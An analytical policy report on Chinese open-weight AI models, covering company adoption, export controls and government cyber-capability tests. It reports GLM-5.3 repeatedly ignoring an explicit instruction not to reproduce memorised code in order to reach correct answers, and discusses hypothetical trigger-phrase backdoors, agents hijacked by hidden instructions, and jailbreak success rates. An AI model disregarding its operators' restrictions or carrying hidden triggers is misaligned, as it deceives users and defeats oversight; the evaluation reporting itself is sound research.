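The report's strongest evidence concerns why companies adopt Chinese models. All three companies told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and that Chinese models compete on each. Through a paid service, an American model can cost up to 30 times as much per token as a Chinese one. But Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, points out that the report does not calculate the cost of running an open model on a company's own hardware, the use that makes the company least dependent on the developer.

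The evidence on the scale of use is less exact. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that American customers requested through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most but not all of which were Chinese. The committees warn that such data could greatly understate total use. However, OpenRouter's customers are price-conscious and may be more inclined to use Chinese models than American businesses as a whole.

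The committees cite Chinese sources as evidence that Beijing wants other countries to depend on its models. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy have written about combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The researchers' phrase is more revealing, but it is not government policy. The committees add that leading developers sustain heavy losses with state help and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says that companies focused on their budgets will ignore security for a lower initial cost, and that China "knows this recipe well".

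Customers may still be able to switch models even if the intention is to make them dependent. DoorDash's co-founder said in July that the company sent its most complex tasks to Anthropic's Fable and simpler ones to Kimi K2.6, according to Huang and Li's *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love*. They also report that DeepSeek's share of AI use on Vercel, an American platform for web developers, rose from 1% in April to 23% in June. The committees could cite that rise as a sign of how fast Chinese models spread, but it also shows how easily customers switch models. Oversea-Chinese Banking, a large Singaporean bank, had built about 30 internal tools on models from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek by August 2025 and said it avoided being locked into any of them, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley*.

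A company that already has the weights also keeps them, whatever Beijing decides. If Chinese developers stopped publishing or raised their prices, the company would lose the next version. Models age quickly, so this would matter within about a year, but the company would have that time to switch. The main drawback of switching would be that the American alternatives are more expensive or less capable. This supports Uren's preferred recommendation, a national programme to build American open-weight models with public computing power and federal customers, more than it supports treating Chinese weights on American servers as a threat comparable to Huawei.

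### Hidden behaviour and political bias

Political bias is the easier of these to find, because anyone can ask a model about Tiananmen Square and read the answer. According to CNAS (2026), CAISI has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 and found that the models align closely with the Communist Party's positions. A user who finds such bias can remove it, as Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes.

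Hidden behaviour is more worrying because a user can't correct something they haven't noticed. In principle, a developer could train a model to write sound code except when a request contains a particular phrase. A tester who never tries the phrase would see nothing wrong, and nobody can yet reliably find such a rule by inspecting the model's weights. The committees' fifth finding depends on this possibility. Uren calls that part of the report "a bit handwavy", since a warning that tests might miss something applies to any AI system, wherever its developer is based. Customers of a closed American model can inspect less of it than users of an open-weight model can.

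The best concrete evidence comes from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity firm. Just Security reports that CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts touched on subjects the Communist Party considers sensitive. A programmer working on software for a Tibetan organisation, for example, might get less secure code and never know why. The result does not show that anyone planted the flaws, because training a model to avoid certain subjects could unintentionally damage its work on nearby ones. The software is equally insecure either way, and a standard coding test with no political content would miss the problem.

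Other evidence points to poor security rather than sabotage. According to a report quoted in The Washington Times (2026), agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, so this weakness could let an outsider take control of a company's system. The defect is serious, but testers found it by ordinary means, and a developer could fix it in the next version.

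The suspicion of sabotage draws on China's National Intelligence Law, which, as War on the Rocks notes, requires companies to "support, assist, and cooperate" with state intelligence work. Beijing could therefore ask a developer to sabotage a model. That is a reason for caution in a military network or a power station, but it isn't evidence that Beijing has made such a request.

DoorDash's precautions show roughly how far a careful company can protect itself. It checks each model file against a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and accepts only file formats designed not to run hidden code when the model loads. These steps guard against tampering after publication, but not against a flaw that the developer trained into the model. To guard against such flaws, DoorDash treats all of the model's output, including proposed actions, as untrusted and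 applies several overlapping checks to it. The remaining risk is probably acceptable for a food-delivery company, though an electricity company might reasonably decide it is too high.

### Help to attackers

The committees' evidence that Chinese models help attackers includes tests of how well the models exploit software flaws and a series of breaches at South Korean financial institutions. Of the committees' concerns, this is the most relevant to the shared danger in Loke and Casper's argument and the least affected by American companies' purchasing decisions. If Airbnb stopped using Qwen, criminals could still download it. A commentary on ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) objects to a US ban on Chinese models for the same reason, that everyone else in the world would still have access to them.

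The committees recommend barring Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These restrictions could reduce dependence on the models and limit the damage from any hidden behaviour in them. They would do almost nothing to stop an attacker from using the models, so evidence that Chinese models are good at hacking is a poor argument for these restrictions.

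### Bessent's case for an American lead

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke to CNBC on the day the committees published their report, after returning from President Trump's meeting with President Xi in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said American AI companies needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. In July, he had said sanctions on Chinese AI companies were "on the table".

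An American lead in AI gives defenders time to patch software only if they can use the leading models, which refused to help Hugging Face after its break-in. In its July notice about DoorDash, the House Homeland Security Committee worried that American cyber defenders might have to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones. A lead confined to a few American companies protects fewer people than Bessent's argument suggests, and it does nothing about attacks on unpatched software.

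Bessent's argument also makes safety concerns hard to tell apart from competitive ones. When officials call a rival's product dangerous and propose to beat it, the warning serves their commercial aims whether or not it is true. One way to separate the two motives is to ask what would satisfy the person giving the warning. A Chinese model with safeguards nobody could remove would reassure someone who feared attackers but alarm someone who feared Chinese market share. The committees recommend systematically testing Chinese models, but their proposed bans depend on where a model comes from, so a good test result would not lift them.

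The companies and the administration both seem to treat Chinese open models as an object of rivalry. Anysphere gave "geopolitical risk", not a flaw in Kimi, as its reason for considering a move away from Chinese models. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* reports that the administration has considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, to discourage that use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Disclosure could also help customers judge a product's safety, but that was apparently not the main purpose.

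Beijing uses similar language. China's Ministry of State Security has warned people who use American models through unofficial resellers about weak encryption, data retention and possible backdoors, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. These warnings are sensible, and they also help keep Chinese users away from American products.

CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. This is a real defect, even if publicising it helps American competitors. Rivalry makes cooperation on such defects harder, because Chinese officials who see findings used to justify bans have less reason to accept the next one, and American officials have less reason to help a Chinese developer fix the problem. The rivalry does not rule out every agreement. In the same interview, Bessent said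 that the two presidents' understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". Unlike that understanding, however, shared standards for open models would affect what both countries' companies can sell.

### Who owns and operates the server

Samm Sacks, an expert on China's technology policy, argues that a model's safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server it runs on, not on the model's nationality, Semafor reports. She is addressing American companies that worry about their data going to China, and on that point she is right. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China said that DeepSeek's app sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. That doesn't happen when a company runs the model on its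 own server. The Atlantic Council notes that the actions Germany, Italy and Australia have taken against DeepSeek all target the app's transfer of data to China.

But data exposure is separate from dependence, hidden behaviour and help to attackers, and Sacks's argument doesn't fully rebut any of those three concerns. It is strongest on dependence, because a company with the weights on its own server can't lose access to them, although it may still want a better version that only a Chinese developer can supply.

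Controlling the server helps less with hidden behaviour, because anything the developer trained into the model remains in the downloaded weights. If R1 writes worse code on politically sensitive subjects when it runs on a server in Hangzhou, it will also do so on one in Virginia. Nor does it prevent misuse by attackers, who have the same control over a model on their own server as an honest company does.

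## Whether chip controls have lost their hold on Chinese model development

Joint testing of Chinese models and bans on using them both concern models that already exist. Training new ones takes thousands of advanced chips, which Chinese companies can't freely buy. People who hold the third view think this gives Washington more influence over future models than the argument about open weights implies. Whether they are right depends partly on what the chip shortage limits. It could slow the training of large models or restrict how many people a Chinese company can serve, but it can't stop anyone from copying weights that are already public.

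### Training the largest models

The shortage shows most clearly in the amount of computing used for training. According to figures Luong compiled from public data, the largest American training run of 2025 was xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. That was about 33 times as many as the largest Chinese run, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which used about 1.5 × 10^25.

Spending shows a similar gap. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. Another estimate put the Chinese figure as high as $98 billion. A forecast that Chinese spending would stay flat in 2026 now looks too low, since Alibaba alone invested $7.6 billion in the third quarter, 60% more than a year earlier.

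Export controls don't explain the whole gap. Chinese AI companies have struggled to make a profit, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than American rivals even without controls. What Chinese companies said when Washington tightened the controls in November 2026 is better evidence that the controls matter. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect when the company trained its next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Executives have little reason to invent a delay that would worry shareholders.

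The leading Chinese laboratories still use Nvidia chips to build their flagship models, especially in the early stages of training, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. In those stages, the chips have to exchange results constantly. Some inevitably fail, so a developer also needs spare capacity. A company with ten small clusters in different places can't simply use them as one large cluster.

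### Serving many users

Serving a model is easier to divide up, because separate data centres can each run their own copy, but it still takes many chips. At one byte per weight, the weights of one copy of Kimi K3 alone would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, and a large service needs many copies.

Chinese models can be cheap even if their developers have no chips to spare. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 cost about a quarter as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, although the two had the same score on a widely used index of model performance. Kimi K2.5's mixture-of-experts design reduces the computing needed for each token. Luong also reports that Beijing subsidises the use of AI models and that some provinces have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half. Data centres in those provinces were running at only 20 to 30% of capacity, so China has enough buildings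 and power there, but it can still be short of the chips that developers want.

Publishing the weights gets around much of this limit, because companies elsewhere can serve the model on their own chips. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented H200 and B200 chips without using DeepSeek's service, and an American cloud company can do the same for paying customers. Chip controls therefore restrict the Chinese developer's own business and cost it money, since the company that runs the model may keep the revenue, but they do little to restrict the use of its models.

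### Copying published weights

Chip controls have no effect on copies of a model that is already public. A later shortage of chips in China might prevent DeepSeek from improving V4 Pro, but someone in Brazil who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

The controls can therefore improve safety only by delaying the next release. How much they can delay it depends on how far behind the Chinese developers are and how much of that lag comes from a lack of chips.

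### How many months behind

Published estimates of the lag range from about four months to about eight. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model released about seven weeks later. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyber skills. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open models from any country generally trail by about four months.

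| Tester and subject | Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 8 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
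| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

CAISI compares models much as an examination board compares students who have sat different papers. It gives each model *i* an ability θ_i and each task *j* a difficulty δ_j, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability σ(θ_i − δ_j), where σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April 2026, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

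The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as closed models released only two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included two sets of questions that had never been fully public. V4 Pro did much worse on these, scoring 44% on a private test of translating software into other programming languages, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known set of science questions, the scores were 90% and 96%. Developers may have trained on material similar to the public tests, and a test on which every good model scores above 90% is also a poor way to distinguish between them.

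DeepSeek claimed less for V4 than its own scores suggested. Its technical paper said the model trailed the best models by about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Z.ai made a bolder claim for GLM-5.2, placing its coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming test.

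The lag also depends on what is tested. GLM-5.2 was closer to the best closed models on cyber tasks than it was overall, so a single figure for the lag would overstate the time before it could help an attacker. AISI also found a smaller gap on its shorter tasks than on its long simulated attacks, which require a model to follow a plan over many steps. On one of these attacks, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been the best model even when it was new. V4 Pro's lag on that test was therefore more than seven months, outside AISI's headline range of four to seven months. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

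Epoch's estimate of four months includes open models from American and other developers, so it measures how soon a capability becomes available for download rather than how far China is behind the United States. That is the more useful measure for defenders, but it is a poor guide to whether chip controls are working.

All these figures compare a new open model with older closed ones. After its release, the gap grows until the next strong open model appears, so defenders usually have more to worry about from closed models than the release-day lag suggests. None of the tests in the table covers Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, either of which may have changed the gap since July.

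### What a few months are worth

A lag of a given number of months means a larger capability gap when AI is improving quickly. Suppose that the length of cyber tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, doubles every 4.7 months. A closed model with a lead of *L* months can then complete tasks 2^(L/4.7) times as long, which is about 1.8 times for four months and 2.8 times for seven. If an open model could complete tasks that take an expert one hour, the best closed model could complete tasks that take roughly two to three hours.

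Newer closed models make this calculation uncertain. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began in 2023. If these jumps are the start of a faster trend, the same lag means a larger gap in ability. With a doubling every three months, a lag of four to seven months would mean a factor of about 2.5 to 5. The jumps could also be a single step up, after which progress returns to its earlier pace.

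How long Chinese developers will take to match that jump is also unknown. The open models AISI tested caught up with closed models released between November 2025 and February 2026, before the jump. AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether later open models will catch up too. If matching the jump requires much more computing, chip controls could matter more in 2027 than they did in 2026.

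The lag so far doesn't show how much the chips matter. AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed while the controls were in force. CAISI, by contrast, finds that the best American models tend to lead the best Chinese ones by about eight months overall. Neither finding shows what would have happened without controls, or with controls that Chinese companies couldn't get round. The companies have had several ways round the existing ones.

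### Getting more from fewer chips

One way Chinese companies can cope with limited computing is to train more efficiently. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each weight used on each token. Using all of Qwen3-Max's one trillion weights on its 36 trillion tokens would therefore take about 2.2 × 10^26 operations. Luong's figure is only about a fourteenth of that, because the model uses a fraction of its weights on each token. The real saving is smaller, since a model that used all its weights on every token would probably be more capable. But it is still large enough to explain how these companies can train very big models.

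Publishing weights also means that developers don't each have to pay for the most expensive stage of training. A company that wants a specialised model can start with Qwen and pay only for the further training. ByteDance, TikTok's parent, made a small video-description model this way, and it became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025.

American companies can use these methods as well. Luong notes that the designs DeepSeek helped to popularise are now standard among leading developers everywhere. Efficiency lets Chinese developers reach a given level of capability with fewer chips, but a company with more chips still has an advantage because it can combine the same designs with more computing power.

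### Gains from using AI in factories

Luong's larger objection to the chip controls is that they aim at the wrong part of the competition. Besides the cycle in which developers improve one another's open models, *Two Loops* describes a second cycle, in the physical economy, that doesn't need the most advanced chips. For example, a factory adapts a small open model to inspect its products, uses the resulting data about the production line to improve the model, and then gives the better model more of the work.

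One Guangdong factory used AI and images from high-definition cameras to improve quality inspection. Equipment repair rates fell by 20%, and the factory saved more than a million yuan a year. Luong also cites a paper by Nvidia researchers, who argue that small models can handle most of the routine work of AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of large ones. If most of AI's economic value comes from such uses, China's huge manufacturing industry could give the country an advantage that chip controls don't affect.

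That could well happen, but one successful factory doesn't show that the gains build up across a whole economy. Factories may keep their data to themselves, and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie has complained that China's high-quality data are "fragmented and scattered". Data-protection law also makes some kinds of sharing harder. The cycle of open development has a similar weakness, because a company that downloads a model and adapts it in private sends nothing back to the developer.

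Luong gives good reasons to doubt that the controls will preserve American economic leadership, but much weaker reasons to think they can't delay a dangerous model. Millions of pictures of faulty car parts will help a model detect defects, but they are unlikely to teach it to attack a power grid. The most dangerous general abilities have so far appeared first in very large models, whose training the chip controls do affect.

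### Learning from American models

Distillation lets a developer benefit from somebody else's computing power. The developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek has openly used the outputs of its R1 model to train a much smaller Qwen model, which it claims can outperform OpenAI's o1-mini.

The dispute is about distilling closed American models, whose developers forbid customers to use the models' answers to train competitors. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek doing so, but did not publish it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, technical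 details of the requests and information from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this. In November, the House committees went further and attributed much of China's apparent progress to distillation.

DeepSeek has denied part of the accusation. In material published with a scientific paper on R1 in September 2025, its researchers said the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model may have contained text written by other companies' AI. Such text would be hard to avoid on today's internet, and this is a reasonable answer to the claim about R1. But it came before Anthropic's accusation and doesn't address the fraudulent accounts.

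Even if Anthropic is right, distillation could replace only part of a developer's training. At a generous 10,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges would total 160 billion tokens, less than 0.5 per cent of the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Good examples of reasoning or programming are worth far more than ordinary web pages, so they could still save much expensive experimentation late in training. But the developer would need its own chips for the rest of the training, would depend on continued access to the models it was copying, and would find it hard to overtake them.

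Distillation might also help explain why Chinese models do better on familiar tests than on new ones, since a model can learn to imitate a stronger model's answers without gaining all of its ability. But training on material that resembles the tests would produce the same pattern, so CAISI's results don't prove that distillation took place.

### Rented, licensed and smuggled chips

Renting chips abroad, which is often legal, has probably been the most important way around the controls. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that overseas data centres would provide 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027. About three quarters of the rented capacity is in South-East Asia, according to a Deutsche Welle report relayed in UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

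As a rough illustration, if China's total computing capacity doubled every year, suddenly losing 24% of it would return the country to its level a little under five months earlier. The effect on new flagship models could be greater, because companies rent abroad to get the advanced chips they lack at home. It could be smaller if they moved less demanding work to Chinese chips and saved their best chips for training.

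Licensed sales have mattered less than January's decision on the H200 suggested they would. Hindustan Times refers to US approval of nearly 900,000 AI chip shipments, but the approved chips may not have reached China. By November, Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" H200s there, CNA reports. The H200 decision could account for recent Chinese models only if enough of the chips arrived in time to train them.

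Smuggled chips are harder to count. Chinese companies have built several large clusters with them, including some with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but industry insiders told Hindustan Times that the clusters fall far short of what training requires. Blackwell Ultra chips were also found in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. Nobody seems to have confirmed his claim.

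DePue's claim, if true, undermines the common argument that the quality of Chinese models proves their developers can manage without advanced American chips. Training on banned chips would mean that enforcement had failed and that the developers thought the chips were worth the legal risk.

### The November 2026 rule

On 15 November 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they can't buy (BIS, 2026), and the department filed it the next day. The rule followed a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China.

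Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of chips' combined computing power. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share work count as one, so a company can't avoid the limit by spreading a single training run across several buildings.

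This limit restricts training much more than serving models to customers. An H100 can carry out about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might keep it working at 40% of that speed. At that rate, 750 H100s would need about 19 months to train Qwen3-Max and more than 50 years to train Grok 4. But 750 H200s, which have more memory, could hold about 37 copies of Kimi K3. A company might also be able to rent smaller numbers of chips from many unconnected data centres, which would help it serve customers but not train a large model.

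The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data centre that starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit needs permission, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), although some news reports said that the whole rule would take effect after 90 days. Existing suppliers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

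The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that it also removes the old licence requirement for the weights of advanced closed models, which the government had never enforced.

The rule almost immediately led bankers to reconsider plans to finance chips that a Singaporean company would rent to ByteDance, and led Alibaba to warn that some of its overseas expansion might suffer. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, expects the rule to end most Chinese laboratories' remote access. These are early signs of lost computing power, and any effect on the models would take months to appear.

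Companies may still find ways round the rule. They can continue to lease data centres inside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*, and some are looking for local partners in America and Europe without obvious links to China. A court might also object to the rule. The Commerce Department used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, and it supported a bill to give it authority over such services, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether the department has the power to impose every part of the rule.

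The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their most advanced products made abroad. Chinese developers will have to rely more on Huawei, which makes up for its slower chips by linking very large numbers of them. Huawei plans two new chips for 2027, but on the companies' own specifications they will still trail Nvidia's best.

DeepSeek is already training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, people familiar with the work told Hindustan Times. CAISI could measure V5's lag the same way it measured V4 Pro's. If V5 was trained mainly on Huawei hardware and was no more than eight months behind, that would be the best evidence yet that chip controls no longer constrain training. A much longer lag would suggest that rented and smuggled Nvidia chips had made the controls look less effective than they could be.

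## How dangerous the released models are, and to whom

Anyone can already download GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Loke and Casper want the US and Chinese governments to begin safety cooperation with such models because both countries face misuse of them. The two governments share this interest only if the models can do serious harm to China as well as the United States. Most of the evidence concerns cyberattacks.

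### Kimi K3 in joint British and American tests

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published the results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot had promised to release the full weights. One of the tests was Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. It has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the browser do something it should not. It earns credit in stages: crashing the program, then reading and changing memory that should be out of reach, and finally running any code the attacker chooses.

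*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 32% for K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 earned all of its credit in the earlier stages of the tasks. It did not reach full code execution, which lets an attacker take over a target, on any of the 41 tasks, whereas the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

CAISI had published separate scores for GLM-5.2 a few days earlier, alongside those of three American models and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The second test in the table consists of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a program to recover hidden text.

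| Model | ExploitBench | Capture-the-flag puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No score | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

Neither document explains why GLM-5.2's figure is 21.4% in one and 24% in the other, but the difference is small compared with the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models.

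The joint evaluation also included a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The best closed models had completed it in six and seven of their ten.

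One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate could be useful to a criminal who doesn't care which company he robs. If the true rate were 10% and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 similar networks would have about an 88% chance of getting all the way through at least one.

Real networks are harder to attack than this simulation, which has no defenders or defensive software and doesn't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. Its builders also included a route to the goal, and the model starts with access to the network. On a real network, a clumsy early attempt might alert someone who then blocks later ones. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Many clinics, schools and small firms probably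 have such systems.

The scores compare what the models can do, which differs from what an attacker can get them to do. To measure the American models' full ability, the testers switched off the filters around them, which are on in the public versions. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the tests. So for an ordinary criminal, the practical advantage of the American models is smaller than the scores suggest.

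### What GLM-5.2 refuses

Chinese developers' safeguards have improved unevenly since CAISI found a DeepSeek model that refused no request for help with hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 plainly malicious requests CAISI gave it. It still refused most of them when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

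CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten of the ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working exploit but state no malicious purpose. The model never refused, in sessions of up to 300 turns. Security professionals write exploits to show that a flaw is serious, so a model that refused all these requests would be useless for this work. A criminal's request looks the same as theirs if he leaves out his purpose, and nobody is monitoring for suspicious patterns when he runs the model himself.

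GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an agent obeys hostile instructions, such as ones hidden in an email. Hijacking mainly endangers the model's own users. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 worked. It also withstood more rounds of automated attack than other open-weight models, though fewer than the closed American models.

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so these results show the least help an attacker could expect.

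### GLM-5.3

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published an assessment on 17 September. Its main conclusion, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, was that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date.

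The House committees also cite a September report by an American developer they do not name. Their description fits *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of the model for Anthropic. In April, Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders because it could build complete exploits without human help. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 also has strong abilities of this kind.

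*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference could easily be chance. On a harder internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 had never succeeded on any of them.

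Researchers also worked with the model to look for unreported flaws. In one session it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working exploit from public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and a second known one. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40. If that result is typical, waiting a few days to install a security update is riskier than it used to be.

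Anthropic claims that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past Claude's. Someone without Anthropic's commercial interest needs to check this, because the company sells restricted access to competing models and benefits if readers conclude that open release is reckless. Others did, however, reach similar conclusions to Anthropic's about GLM-5.3's abilities.

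Irregular, a company that tests the cyber skills of AI models, ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on a set of realistic attacks with many dependent steps. GLM-5.2 solved none of them. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but then failed to build on it. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once each and refused none. In those three, it moved from one application to services inside the network, coordinated work on several machines, and wrote and repaired scripts to extract data. Irregular had not recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model.

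Another Irregular test suggests that such scores can partly reflect memorised code. The model had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code, and code memorised from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that has memorised the original program can spot a planted change by comparison, but this wouldn't help it find a flaw that had always been there. Irregular has seen closed models do this as well. This is less of a concern for Anthropic's sessions on unreported flaws, because the model could not have memorised a flaw that nobody had published.

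Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code it remembered, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach the right answer. It might also ignore other restrictions when a company gives it access to internal systems, so this behavior is a danger to legitimate users even if no criminal is involved.

The House committees conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. Anthropic's comparison supports this, but it measures GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview, which was announced in April, so GLM-5.3 may still trail the strongest American models of September by a wide margin. The comparison is also worrying for someone defending a hospital, because GLM-5.3 is public, while few criminals could have used Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with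 it, but their head start helped only where somebody had fixed the flaws and users had installed the fixes before an equally capable model became public.

### The South Korean breaches

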